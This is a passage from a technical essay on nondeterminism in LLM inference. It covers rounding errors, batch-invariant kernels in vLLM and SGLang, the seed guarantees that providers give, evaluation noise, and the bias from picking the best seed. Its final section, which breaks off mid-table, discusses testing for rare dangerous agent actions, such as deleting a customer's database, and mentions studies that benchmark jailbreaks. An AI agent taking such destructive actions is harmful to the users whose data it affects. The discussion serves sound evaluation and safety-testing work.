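The FP32 format has 23 binary digits after the point instead of 7, and in this example both orders give the same total. More digits make such errors smaller but don't remove them. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in an even more precise format, where eight numbers that should cancel to zero gave 102 different totals when added in random orders.

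A model performs a huge number of additions to score a single token. Their order depends on the kernels, small programs that run on the graphics processor (GPU). To add up a long list quickly, a kernel can split it into pieces, give each piece to a different core of the processor, and then add the partial sums. Whether it does so depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests from several users that a server processes together. Each core can add up a whole list when the batch is large, but in a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits the lists, which changes the order of additions for the same request.

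Batch size depends on traffic, so other people's requests can change a user's result even though none of their text enters the user's conversation. The server can still be deterministic, in that the same full set of requests always produces the same replies, but each user controls only one of those requests.

Yuan and colleagues instead say the order changes because the GPU's parallel threads run in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. The kernels that generate text almost never add results in the order the cores finish. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, but multiplying one row alone gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Engineers can make output repeatable by writing kernels that add in the same order for every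 batch size.

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case that Yuan and colleagues examined, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, with the same prompt and the same text so far, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the rest of the two replies can differ too.

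Rounding can also change the output of seeded sampling, but at different points in the text. Suppose the program uses the cumulative rule, the first token has probability 0.5, and the generator gives 0.4995, so the program writes the first token. If rounding lowers that token's probability to 0.499, the same random number selects the second token instead.

If rounding moves one such boundary by 0.001 at every step, each step has a chance of 0.001 of changing. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change is

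$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Long replies are harder to repeat than short ones. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns customers that replies are generally less deterministic when the request sets a higher length limit, even with a fixed seed.

### How much outputs vary in practice

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. At the next token, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

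The 80 texts are not a representative sample of what the model would write at a higher temperature. A rounding error can change the greedy choice only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. At temperature 1, the model would have picked those two tokens about equally often, but the rounding errors split the runs 992 to 8. Rounding errors also have no effect at steps where one token is clearly ahead, although sampling would sometimes choose another token there.

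Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's score across the set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

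| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length in tokens, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

With 30 problems, a difference of 9.15 points is almost three problems, which is large for a test that should give the same score every time. The reasoning models vary most because their replies are long and often contain near-ties. For the first model in the table, the 12 set-ups produced different texts for over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a larger set, when run in BF16, but for only 2.2% in FP32. Yuan and colleagues tested only small models, none with more than 70 billion parameters, but the Feynman replies show that larger models diverge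 as well.

FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the model's weights in BF16 and convert them to FP32 just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and the output text differs on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

Averaging over many sampled runs makes the choice of hardware matter less. In BF16, the standard deviation of the first model's average AIME'24 score across six set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. In FP32 with 64 runs, it was 0.7 points, higher than in BF16, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small number of problems.

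### Engines that can repeat a run

Engineers make a kernel independent of the batch by fixing how it splits its work. Suppose a model must combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might divide them into enough equal parts to keep the cores busy, such as four parts of 250. A batch-invariant kernel uses a fixed part size, such as 256, so it always makes three parts of 256 and one of the remaining 232, however many cores are free.

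Deterministic inference is slower. When Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, the ordinary version of vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds and a faster deterministic version took 42 seconds.

Developers of SGLang, another open-source engine, built a deterministic mode on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests in which they sent the same prompts 50 times in batches of different sizes and contents. The ordinary engine gave up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave one. The deterministic mode was 34% slower on average with two of the three attention programs it supports, and about 45% to 55% slower with the third. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

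Batch-invariant kernels make the scores repeatable, but sampling also needs repeatable noise. PyTorch's standard sampling function can give different results when the batch changes. SGLang replaces it with a version of the Gumbel-max rule that computes the noise directly from the seed, so the same scores and seed always give the same token. The default seed in this mode is 42, according to SGLang's current documentation. A user who wants several different replies to one prompt has to supply a different seed for each.

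vLLM's default seed of 0 does not guarantee repeatable output. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the engine makes no such guarantee by default, because it would cost speed. For a server that handles live requests, the only way to get one is to turn on batch invariance, and even then the results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as still in beta. It originally needed NVIDIA's H- or B-series GPUs, but now also works on older NVIDIA models and on some AMD and Intel hardware.

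Exact repetition can fail even with batch invariance on. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a report by the engineer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compares greedy text generated in two ways. The ordinary method generates one token at a time. In the other, a small model proposes tokens and the main model checks them four at a time. The outputs should match, but the test sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs while passing on other hardware.

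### What the providers promise

Customers of a hosted model can't choose the engine, GPU or kernels, as someone running an open model can, and providers give them few guarantees that the same seed will produce the same output.

| Service | Seed | Temperature | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | available, but deprecated | depends on the model | "best effort", no guarantee |
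| Anthropic, models up to Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 0 to 1 | no guarantee, even at 0 |
| Anthropic, most later models | none | no setting | no guarantee |
| vLLM with batch invariance | available | available | same hardware and version |
| SGLang in deterministic mode | available, default 42 | available | same seed, same reply |

OpenAI introduced its seed setting in November 2023, promising "(mostly) consistent outputs" in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*. Each reply came with a "system fingerprint", a code for the server's configuration, so that users could see when the configuration had changed. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on them. OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, but a user in the forum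 thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* complains that Responses has no seed setting.

Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for programmers, lists no seed setting and says that models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not let users set the temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to be an exception, because Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still mention requests to it with a non-default temperature. Where users can set the temperature to 0, Anthropic warns that the results "will not be fully deterministic".

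These changes can mislead an experimenter who reuses old code. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A program that asks for temperature 0 would run without an error, but the model would still sample.

### What no decoding seed controls

Even if the model is repeatable, an agent's run can change because of the computer it works on and the services it calls. For example, a slow reply can make a command time out, or a program can run out of memory.

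Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures the effect of one of these factors, the computing resources available to the agent. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, under six resource settings, keeping the model, tasks and surrounding program the same. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit.

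| Resource limit | Tasks that failed because of the infrastructure |
|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0.5% |

The agent's score rose by 6 percentage points between the strictest memory limit and the loosest. Most of the increase came after the limit passed three times the recommended amount. Up to that point, extra memory prevented crashes, but mostly in tasks the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond it, the agent could use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistical fitting task, some models start by installing a large set of Python libraries, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and succeed under either limit.

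On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but it did not measure this. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

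The 6-point gap shows that two laboratories could use the same model and seed and still get different results if their resource limits differ. Anthropic changed the limits on purpose, so the gap does not measure how much scores vary when someone repeats a test on the same set-up. To repeat an agent's run exactly, an experimenter has to restore the files and the resource limits, and either make the outside services behave identically or record their responses and replay them.

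### Uses of a repeatable run

Repeatability is most clearly useful for debugging. If an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of 500, a developer who can replay that run can examine each step, change one line of the program, and see whether the mistake disappears. Without repeatability, the mistake might disappear by chance. LMSYS reports that the developers of SGLang and of the training program slime also ran the same reinforcement learning twice and got identical curves. If a curve changes after someone edits the code, the edit is therefore the likely cause.

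An auditor can check a log by using the model's weights, the prompt, the seed, the engine version and the type of GPU to recompute each reply and compare it with the logged one. If the agent used tools, the auditor also needs their recorded responses. A mismatch means the log is wrong or some part of the set-up differs. This check isn't possible with a hosted model that doesn't guarantee repeatability, so developers using one should save the full transcript of every run instead of relying on a seed to recreate it.

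Sharing seeds can also make comparisons more precise. Suppose one version of an agent succeeds on a task in 50% of runs and a new version succeeds in 55%. If the two versions use independent seeds, the difference between their results in a pair of runs (1, 0 or −1) has a variance of 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975. If they instead use the same seed in each pair, and the new version succeeds on every seed where the old one does, the difference is 1 in 5% of pairs and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.0475. The experimenter then needs only about a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

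Even when two versions share a seed, the same random numbers are used for different choices once the versions write different tokens, and the results may be almost as unrelated as with independent seeds. The experimenter also needs many pairs of runs, each with a newly drawn seed, because a single seed shows only which version did better with one set of draws.

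## Whether seeded runs predict average performance in deployment

A developer runs an agent once on each of 500 tasks, with a randomly drawn seed for each run, and the agent solves 320. The developer reports a score of 64% and expects users to see about the same success rate. This is reasonable in principle, because an average depends only on how likely each run is to succeed. If the generator's output can pass for independent random numbers, a run from a drawn seed is as likely to succeed as a run in deployment.

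To predict average performance in deployment, the test must also use the deployed agent's temperature, prompt and scaffold (the program that surrounds the model and runs its tools), tasks that resemble those users bring, and an environment that varies as it does in use. The test needs enough runs, and the seeds must differ between tasks and not be selected for their results.

### The error in an average score

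A score can be wrong by chance because the test happened to contain easy or hard tasks, or because the agent was lucky or unlucky on them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise, and credits Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, with applying the distinction to language models. Suppose an agent solves item $x$ with probability $p(x)$. A tester draws $n$ items at random and runs each one $K$ times, with a separate seed for every run. The variance of the average score is

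$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{nK}, \qquad \sigma_D^2 = \mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)], \quad \sigma_P^2 = \mathrm{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]$$

and its square root is the standard error. Repeating the same items reduces only the second term, while adding new items reduces both. A tester who can afford a fixed number of runs should therefore spread them over as many different items as possible.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

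In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much agents' scores vary from run to run. They tested three open models from 2025 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperatures with each model. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within a combination, the highest of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points above the lowest. A developer who ran each task only once, as is usual, could have reported any of the ten scores.

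The scores in the study varied about as much as independent coin tosses would. If an agent solved each of 500 tasks with probability 1/2, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The standard deviations in the study were lower, between 0.7 and 1.8 points, partly because agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average with a scaffold called R2E-Gym. In five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. If it had been certain either to solve or to fail each task, both would have been 34.4%.

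We can use the variance formula to estimate how much of the error comes from each source. This agent's single-run scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The tasks were the same in every run, so this variation is all prediction noise. That makes $\sigma_P^2$ about 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11. A single yes-or-no result with an average of 0.344 has a total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23, which leaves about 0.11 for $\sigma_D^2$.

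| Runs per task | Standard error, same 500 tasks | Standard error, new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 points |

The last column is the relevant one for deployment because users bring new tasks. For this reason, Wang criticises studies that measure only the variation between runs.

Two runs of the same task usually diverge within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview with the other scaffold, nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it searched a single file and eventually put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory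 and solved the task.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) did not make the scores more stable. With nano-agent, the standard deviation for Devstral-2, the largest model, was 1.1 points at temperature 0.2 and 1.6 at temperature 0. The increase may be due to chance, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. The variation at temperature 0 comes from the inference engine and the environment.

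### One seed for every item

The variance formula assumes that each run has its own random numbers. A single seed can supply them for a whole evaluation if the generator continues from one item to the next. The formula fails if the program restarts the generator from the same seed for every item. This can happen in SGLang's deterministic mode, for example, if the user keeps the default seed of 42.

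Suppose an agent faces 1,000 prompts and has a 1% chance of failing on each, depending only on its first token. If each prompt has its own seed, the tester sees about 10 failures, with a standard deviation of about 3. Now suppose all the prompts share one seed, the program uses the cumulative rule, and the failing token comes first in the token order. That token covers the interval from 0 to 0.01 for every prompt, and every prompt gets the same random number. If that number is below 0.01, the agent fails on all 1,000 prompts, and otherwise it fails on none.

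The expected number of failures is still 10, but no single test can produce a count near that. When seeded with 12345, L'Ecuyer's small generator gives 0.0966 as its first number, so a tester who always used that seed would never see a failure, however many prompts they added.

To include this effect in the formula, let $A(x, e)$ be the result on item $x$ with seed $e$, and suppose the tester uses each of $K$ drawn seeds for all $n$ items. The variance becomes

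$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{nK} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{c}{K}, \qquad c = \mathrm{Var}_e\big[\mathrm{E}_x[A(x,e)]\big]$$

$c$ measures how much the choice of seed shifts the average score over all possible items. It is also the covariance between the results on two randomly drawn items that share a seed. This term shrinks only with more seeds, not with more items. In the example, $c$ is 0.0099, and the standard deviation of the number of failures rises from 3 to 99.

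The Gumbel-max rule makes the example less extreme. If two prompts share a failing token but no other likely tokens, a failure on one makes a failure on the other about 50% likely. With 1,000 such prompts, the number of failures has a standard deviation of about 70.

Even a weak correlation between items matters when there are many of them. With 1,000 items at even odds and separate seeds, the standard error from prediction noise is 1.6 points. If a shared seed creates a correlation of 0.04 between items, the standard error is 10 points.

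The correlation is probably weaker for long replies, because the same random numbers soon apply to different choices. The risk is greatest when the score depends on one token, such as a multiple-choice letter or a yes-or-no verdict. A tester can check for correlation by running the whole benchmark several times, each time with a different seed shared by all items. If the standard deviation of the scores is much larger than $\sqrt{\sigma_P^2/n}$, the items are correlated.

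### Testing the agent that people use

Wang points out that averaging more runs leaves the expected score unchanged. Fixing the seed also leaves it unchanged, but lowering the temperature changes it. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.6 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding always gives the right answer, but users who sample get it only 60% of the time. If we swap the two probabilities, greedy decoding is always wrong and sampling is right 40% of the time. A greedy score can therefore be higher or lower than the sampled one.

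The coding study includes this comparison. The table shows average scores over ten runs, first at the temperature each model's developers recommend and then at 0.

| Model and recommended temperature | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | nano-agent | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 22.3% |
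| Devstral-2, 0.2 | nano-agent | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 35.4% |

A greedy test would have underestimated DeepSWE-preview by 11 to 15 points, and repeating it would not have corrected this. For Devstral-2, a greedy test would have made no clear difference, perhaps because a temperature of 0.2 is close to greedy.

Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that fills in masked words in any order, on school mathematics problems. A greedy answer was right 70.17% of the time, and the most common answer among ten samples was right 77.05% of the time. The second figure predicts the performance of a product that takes ten samples and votes. It doesn't show whether a product that samples once would do better or worse than a greedy one.

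The scaffold can affect performance even more than the temperature does. At temperature 0.2, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. This 28.6-point gap is almost five times the widest spread between repeated runs.

*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found smaller effects from minor changes to the prompt. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it changed scores by less than 2 points. A different version of the same mathematics problems changed them by up to 3.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer usually changed the score by more than 5 points. Some evaluation programs always put the correct answer first, which tended to raise scores.

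### Choosing a seed after seeing the score

Zhu and colleagues also tested the same models with 16 randomly chosen seeds, running every item 16 times from each seed. They used GPQA Diamond and two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems. Their standard test averages 64 runs with new seeds, and its scores never changed by more than 1.4 points between two repeats. Scores differed far more from seed to seed. With some seeds, a smaller model matched or beat a larger one.

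They conclude that scores are extremely sensitive to the seed, but the comparison exaggerates the sensitivity. Sixteen runs from one seed are mostly the same run repeated. For the smallest model, the score had settled after the first run in 37 of 48 combinations of seed and benchmark. Each of these fixed-seed scores therefore contains about as much information as one run, while the standard test averages 64 runs. Much of the difference between seeds is the ordinary error of a single run on a small test.

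The sampling error in a single run is large enough that choosing the seed can raise a score substantially. If a model solves each of 30 problems with probability 1/2, the standard error of a single run is √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 points. The highest of 16 independent scores is on average about 1.77 standard errors above the true value, so reporting the best of 16 seeds adds about 16 points and raises the model's score from 50% to about 66%. Anyone who repeats the test with the published seed would get the same score, because the seed reproduces the same samples. With new seeds, the average would be about 50%.

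Picking the best of several runs raises the score less on larger tests. On 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of ten runs is expected to score about 2.3 points above the mean. DeepSWE-preview's best run with R2E-Gym scored 37.0%, which was 2.6 points above its average.

A fixed seed such as 42 does not cause this bias if the tester chose it out of habit, before seeing any results. The score is then about as informative as one from a seed drawn at random. But running the test again with seed 42 adds almost no new information, so repeated runs do not average out the error.

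### An environment that never changes

Runs that vary the decoding seed but keep the environment fixed can misestimate average performance in deployment. Suppose a shopping agent succeeds 90% of the time when an item is in stock and 10% of the time when it is not, and items are out of stock one day in five. Its average in deployment is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If the tester runs the agent only on a copy of the shop saved when everything was in stock, it scores about 90%, however many seeds are used.

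The Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark of Atari 2600 games, had a more severe version of this problem. In almost every game, the same moves from the start always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) describes a program called the Brute, designed to exploit this. It records the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

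Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions" to test whether agents could respond to events. At each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. They compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
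| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions. Adding sticky actions cut the Brute's scores by about 90% but barely changed DQN's.

Other researchers had tried randomising only the start of the game, for example by making the agent wait for a random number of steps. Machado and colleagues report that programs like the Brute still did well, because everything after the start remained deterministic. An agent can learn a separate sequence of moves for each possible start, but when the environment makes a new random draw at every step, the number of possible sequences of events grows too quickly for this to work.

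Sticky actions soon became common. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned them on by default. Scores typically fell, but Rainbow, a newer method, still did better than DQN. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used the same probability of 0.25 in all its experiments.

### Sharing seeds to compare two versions

Sharing a seed between items makes a score less reliable, but sharing seeds between two versions of an agent can reduce the number of runs needed to compare them, as in the earlier example with success rates of 50% and 55%. On a whole benchmark, each item gets its own seed, and both versions use it. If versions $A$ and $B$ run on the same $n$ items, $K$ times each, the difference between their average scores has variance

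$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_x[p_A(x)-p_B(x)]}{n} + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\kappa}{nK}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two versions' prediction noise, and $\kappa$ is the average covariance between their results on the same item. This covariance is zero with independent seeds, but positive with shared seeds if the versions tend to succeed and fail together. Sharing seeds does not change the expected difference.

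Using the same items for both versions reduces the first term, since similar versions usually find the same items hard. Wang shows how much this helps on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. If two models answer different problems of the same kind, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Either using the same problems or averaging away the prediction noise lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

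Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, reduced the second term by sharing seeds. They gave two models the same Gumbel noise for every token at every step. If the models assign the same probabilities after the same text, they choose the same token, so randomness creates no difference between them. They tested Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in computer science. With shared noise, estimating the difference in the models' scores to the same accuracy took 40% fewer samples. The reduction was up to 75% for more similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, and close to zero for very different models. The models must also have the same token vocabulary, so the method is best suited to comparing successive versions of one model.

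#### When sharing seeds changes the ranking

Sharing seeds between two models never changes the expected difference between their average scores, but it can change how often one beats the other. Suppose the models give the better of two replies with probabilities $p$ and $q$, where $p < q$. With independent seeds, the weaker model wins with probability $p(1-q)$. With shared seeds, it never wins, because whenever it gives the better reply, the stronger model does too.

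Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts in which this changes the ranking.

| Model | Better reply, prompt 1 | Better reply, prompt 2 | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

Model 1 ranks last with independent seeds and first with coupled seeds. They argue that a model's apparent advantage in ordinary comparisons may therefore come from the randomness of generation. But the reversal depends on counting ties as zero. The probability of winning minus the probability of losing is the same under both methods, so both would give the same ranking if a tie counted as half a win. Model 1 would then rank first, consistent with its having the highest average share of better replies, at 70% compared with 69% and 69.5%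 for the others.

Coupling the seeds also changed a ranking of real models. On 500 questions from a chatbot website, with GPT-4o as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with independent seeds, but the original alone came first with coupled seeds. Models normally generate users' replies independently, so the win rate with independent seeds is the one that describes which reply users would prefer if they saw both.

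#### Searching for the best agent on fixed seeds

Developers often compare many versions of an agent and keep the best. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) studies this comparison when all the versions face the same random numbers. It draws $m$ scenarios, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers that determines every later chance event. Each version, or policy, then has a fixed score on those scenarios, so a computer can search for the policy with the highest score.

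This works if the scenarios are accurate for all the policies at once. Suppose each policy's score is within ε of its true value. The best policy then scores at most ε below its true value, and the winner scores at least as high. Since the winner's true value is at most ε below its own score, the winner is at most 2ε worse than the best policy.

Ng and Jordan prove that, for two possible actions, the number of scenarios required grows only polynomially with the complexity of the set of policies and does not depend on the environment's complexity. In one experiment, they used 30 scenarios to train each of ten controllers to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. They tested each controller on 50 rides, and the longest ride was about 1.07 kilometres, compared with the roughly seven kilometres typically ridden by earlier researchers' controllers.

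The more versions a developer tries, the more likely it is that one of them happens to suit the seeds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a limit on this error. For $N$ versions listed in advance and scores between 0 and 1, all the estimates are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. With 500 scenarios and δ = 0.05, this is 6.1 points for one version and 10.3 points for a thousand.

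With infinitely many policies to choose from, no finite number of scenarios may be enough to guarantee accurate scores for all of them. Ng and Jordan construct an environment in which every action wins 1 or loses 1 with equal odds, so every policy's true average is 0. Each action loses on a different set of random numbers that covers half the range from 0 to 1. For any finite list of scenarios, some action's losing set contains none of the numbers in the list, so that action wins in every scenario and scores 1, even though its true average is 0.

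The guarantee for infinitely many actions requires the simulator to turn random numbers into outcomes in a simple way. Language models probably don't meet this condition, since changing one word of a prompt can change which choices the later random numbers decide. A developer who has tried hundreds of prompts on the same seeds should test the best-scoring prompt on new seeds and new tasks.

### Repeats and error bars

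Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating the number of runs from the smallest improvement that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the 5% significance level, each agent needs about

$$2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation of single-run scores. For the typical σ of 1.5 points, this is 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. These numbers apply to a fixed set of tasks, so they do not show that the better agent would also do better on new ones. Bjarnason and colleagues also advise reporting how often at least one of several attempts succeeds and how often all of them do.

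Zhu and colleagues recommend using a new seed for every run, disclosing all the settings, and reporting confidence intervals instead of best scores. They found that averages over 32 runs still typically differed from averages over 64 by about 1 point.

Wang asks researchers to say which kind of noise an error bar covers, and gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. When two models answer the same $n$ questions once each, the standard error of the difference is usually close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is one model's score. For the developer whose agent solved 64% of 500 tasks, this is 2.1 points, so a rival's lead of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

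None of these error bars includes the variation that comes from the training seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only that seed. With greedy decoding, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The test had 1,000 questions, and the usual error bar for a test of that size is about 3.4 points either way. A company that deploys one of these models can ignore this variation because it only needs to know how that model performs, but a researcher who claims that a training method improves scores has to train several models.

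## Whether seeded runs reveal rare behaviour

The developer whose agent solved 64% of 500 tasks knows its success rate to within about 4 points. If none of those 500 runs contained a dangerous action, the developer knows much less about how often the agent acts dangerously. An agent that does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000 would complete 500 runs without an incident 61% of the time. A rate that low hardly affects an average score, but it matters a great deal if the one bad run deletes a customer's database.

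### How much a clean test rules out

If an event has probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an event with a 1% probability on each attempt has about a 60% chance of occurring at least once in 90 attempts.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate of a behaviour that never appears in $n$ runs. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, at least 95% of tests with $n$ runs would show the behaviour. After 500 runs without the behaviour, the developer can rule out rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

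Five hundred clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.6%, which is a loose limit for a widely used system. Broadwater (2026) points out in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that the expected number of incidents is the number of queries times the probability of an incident per query. At a rate of 0.6%, a billion queries would produce six million failures. At a rate of one in a million, they would still produce about 1,000, and a tester would need about three million clean runs to rule out any higher rate.

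The rule of three applies only if each run has its own random numbers. If a tester repeats one prompt 500 times from seed 42 on a server that reproduces its output exactly, the 500 runs count as one, and one run without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%. Sharing a seed between prompts can also reduce the number of independent runs. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts that all failed together or not at all, 99% of tests would show no failure.

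The scorer must also recognise the event. If it misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to about $6/n$. A million runs might contain only one real failure, but a scorer that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would also produce about 1,000 false alarms.

### Greedy decoding reports always or never

In a greedy test, each prompt either always fails or never fails. If each of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of failure, decided by the first token of the reply, the test finds no failures, while users who sample once from each prompt get about ten.

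Greedy results can also make a model look worse than it is. Broadwater tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and found that its failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at temperature 0.8. Broadwater defined failure broadly enough to include gibberish, which made up many of the failures at temperature 0.

Repeating a greedy test does little to fix this, because the replies differ only through variation on the server, such as rounding errors. Broadwater sampled each prompt 100 times at temperature 0 and treated the replies as independent trials, while acknowledging that they might be correlated.

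A greedy test is appropriate if the deployed system also uses greedy decoding. Rare behaviour then depends on which prompts users send, so the tester should add new prompts instead of repeating old ones.

### Bad steps and bad runs

Suppose a tester watches 100 runs of an agent, each 100 steps long, and on average 1% of the agent's steps are bad. The table compares two such agents. One makes an independent random draw at every step, and the other makes a single random draw that determines the whole run.

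| | 1% of steps bad, independently | 1% of runs bad throughout |
|---|---|---|
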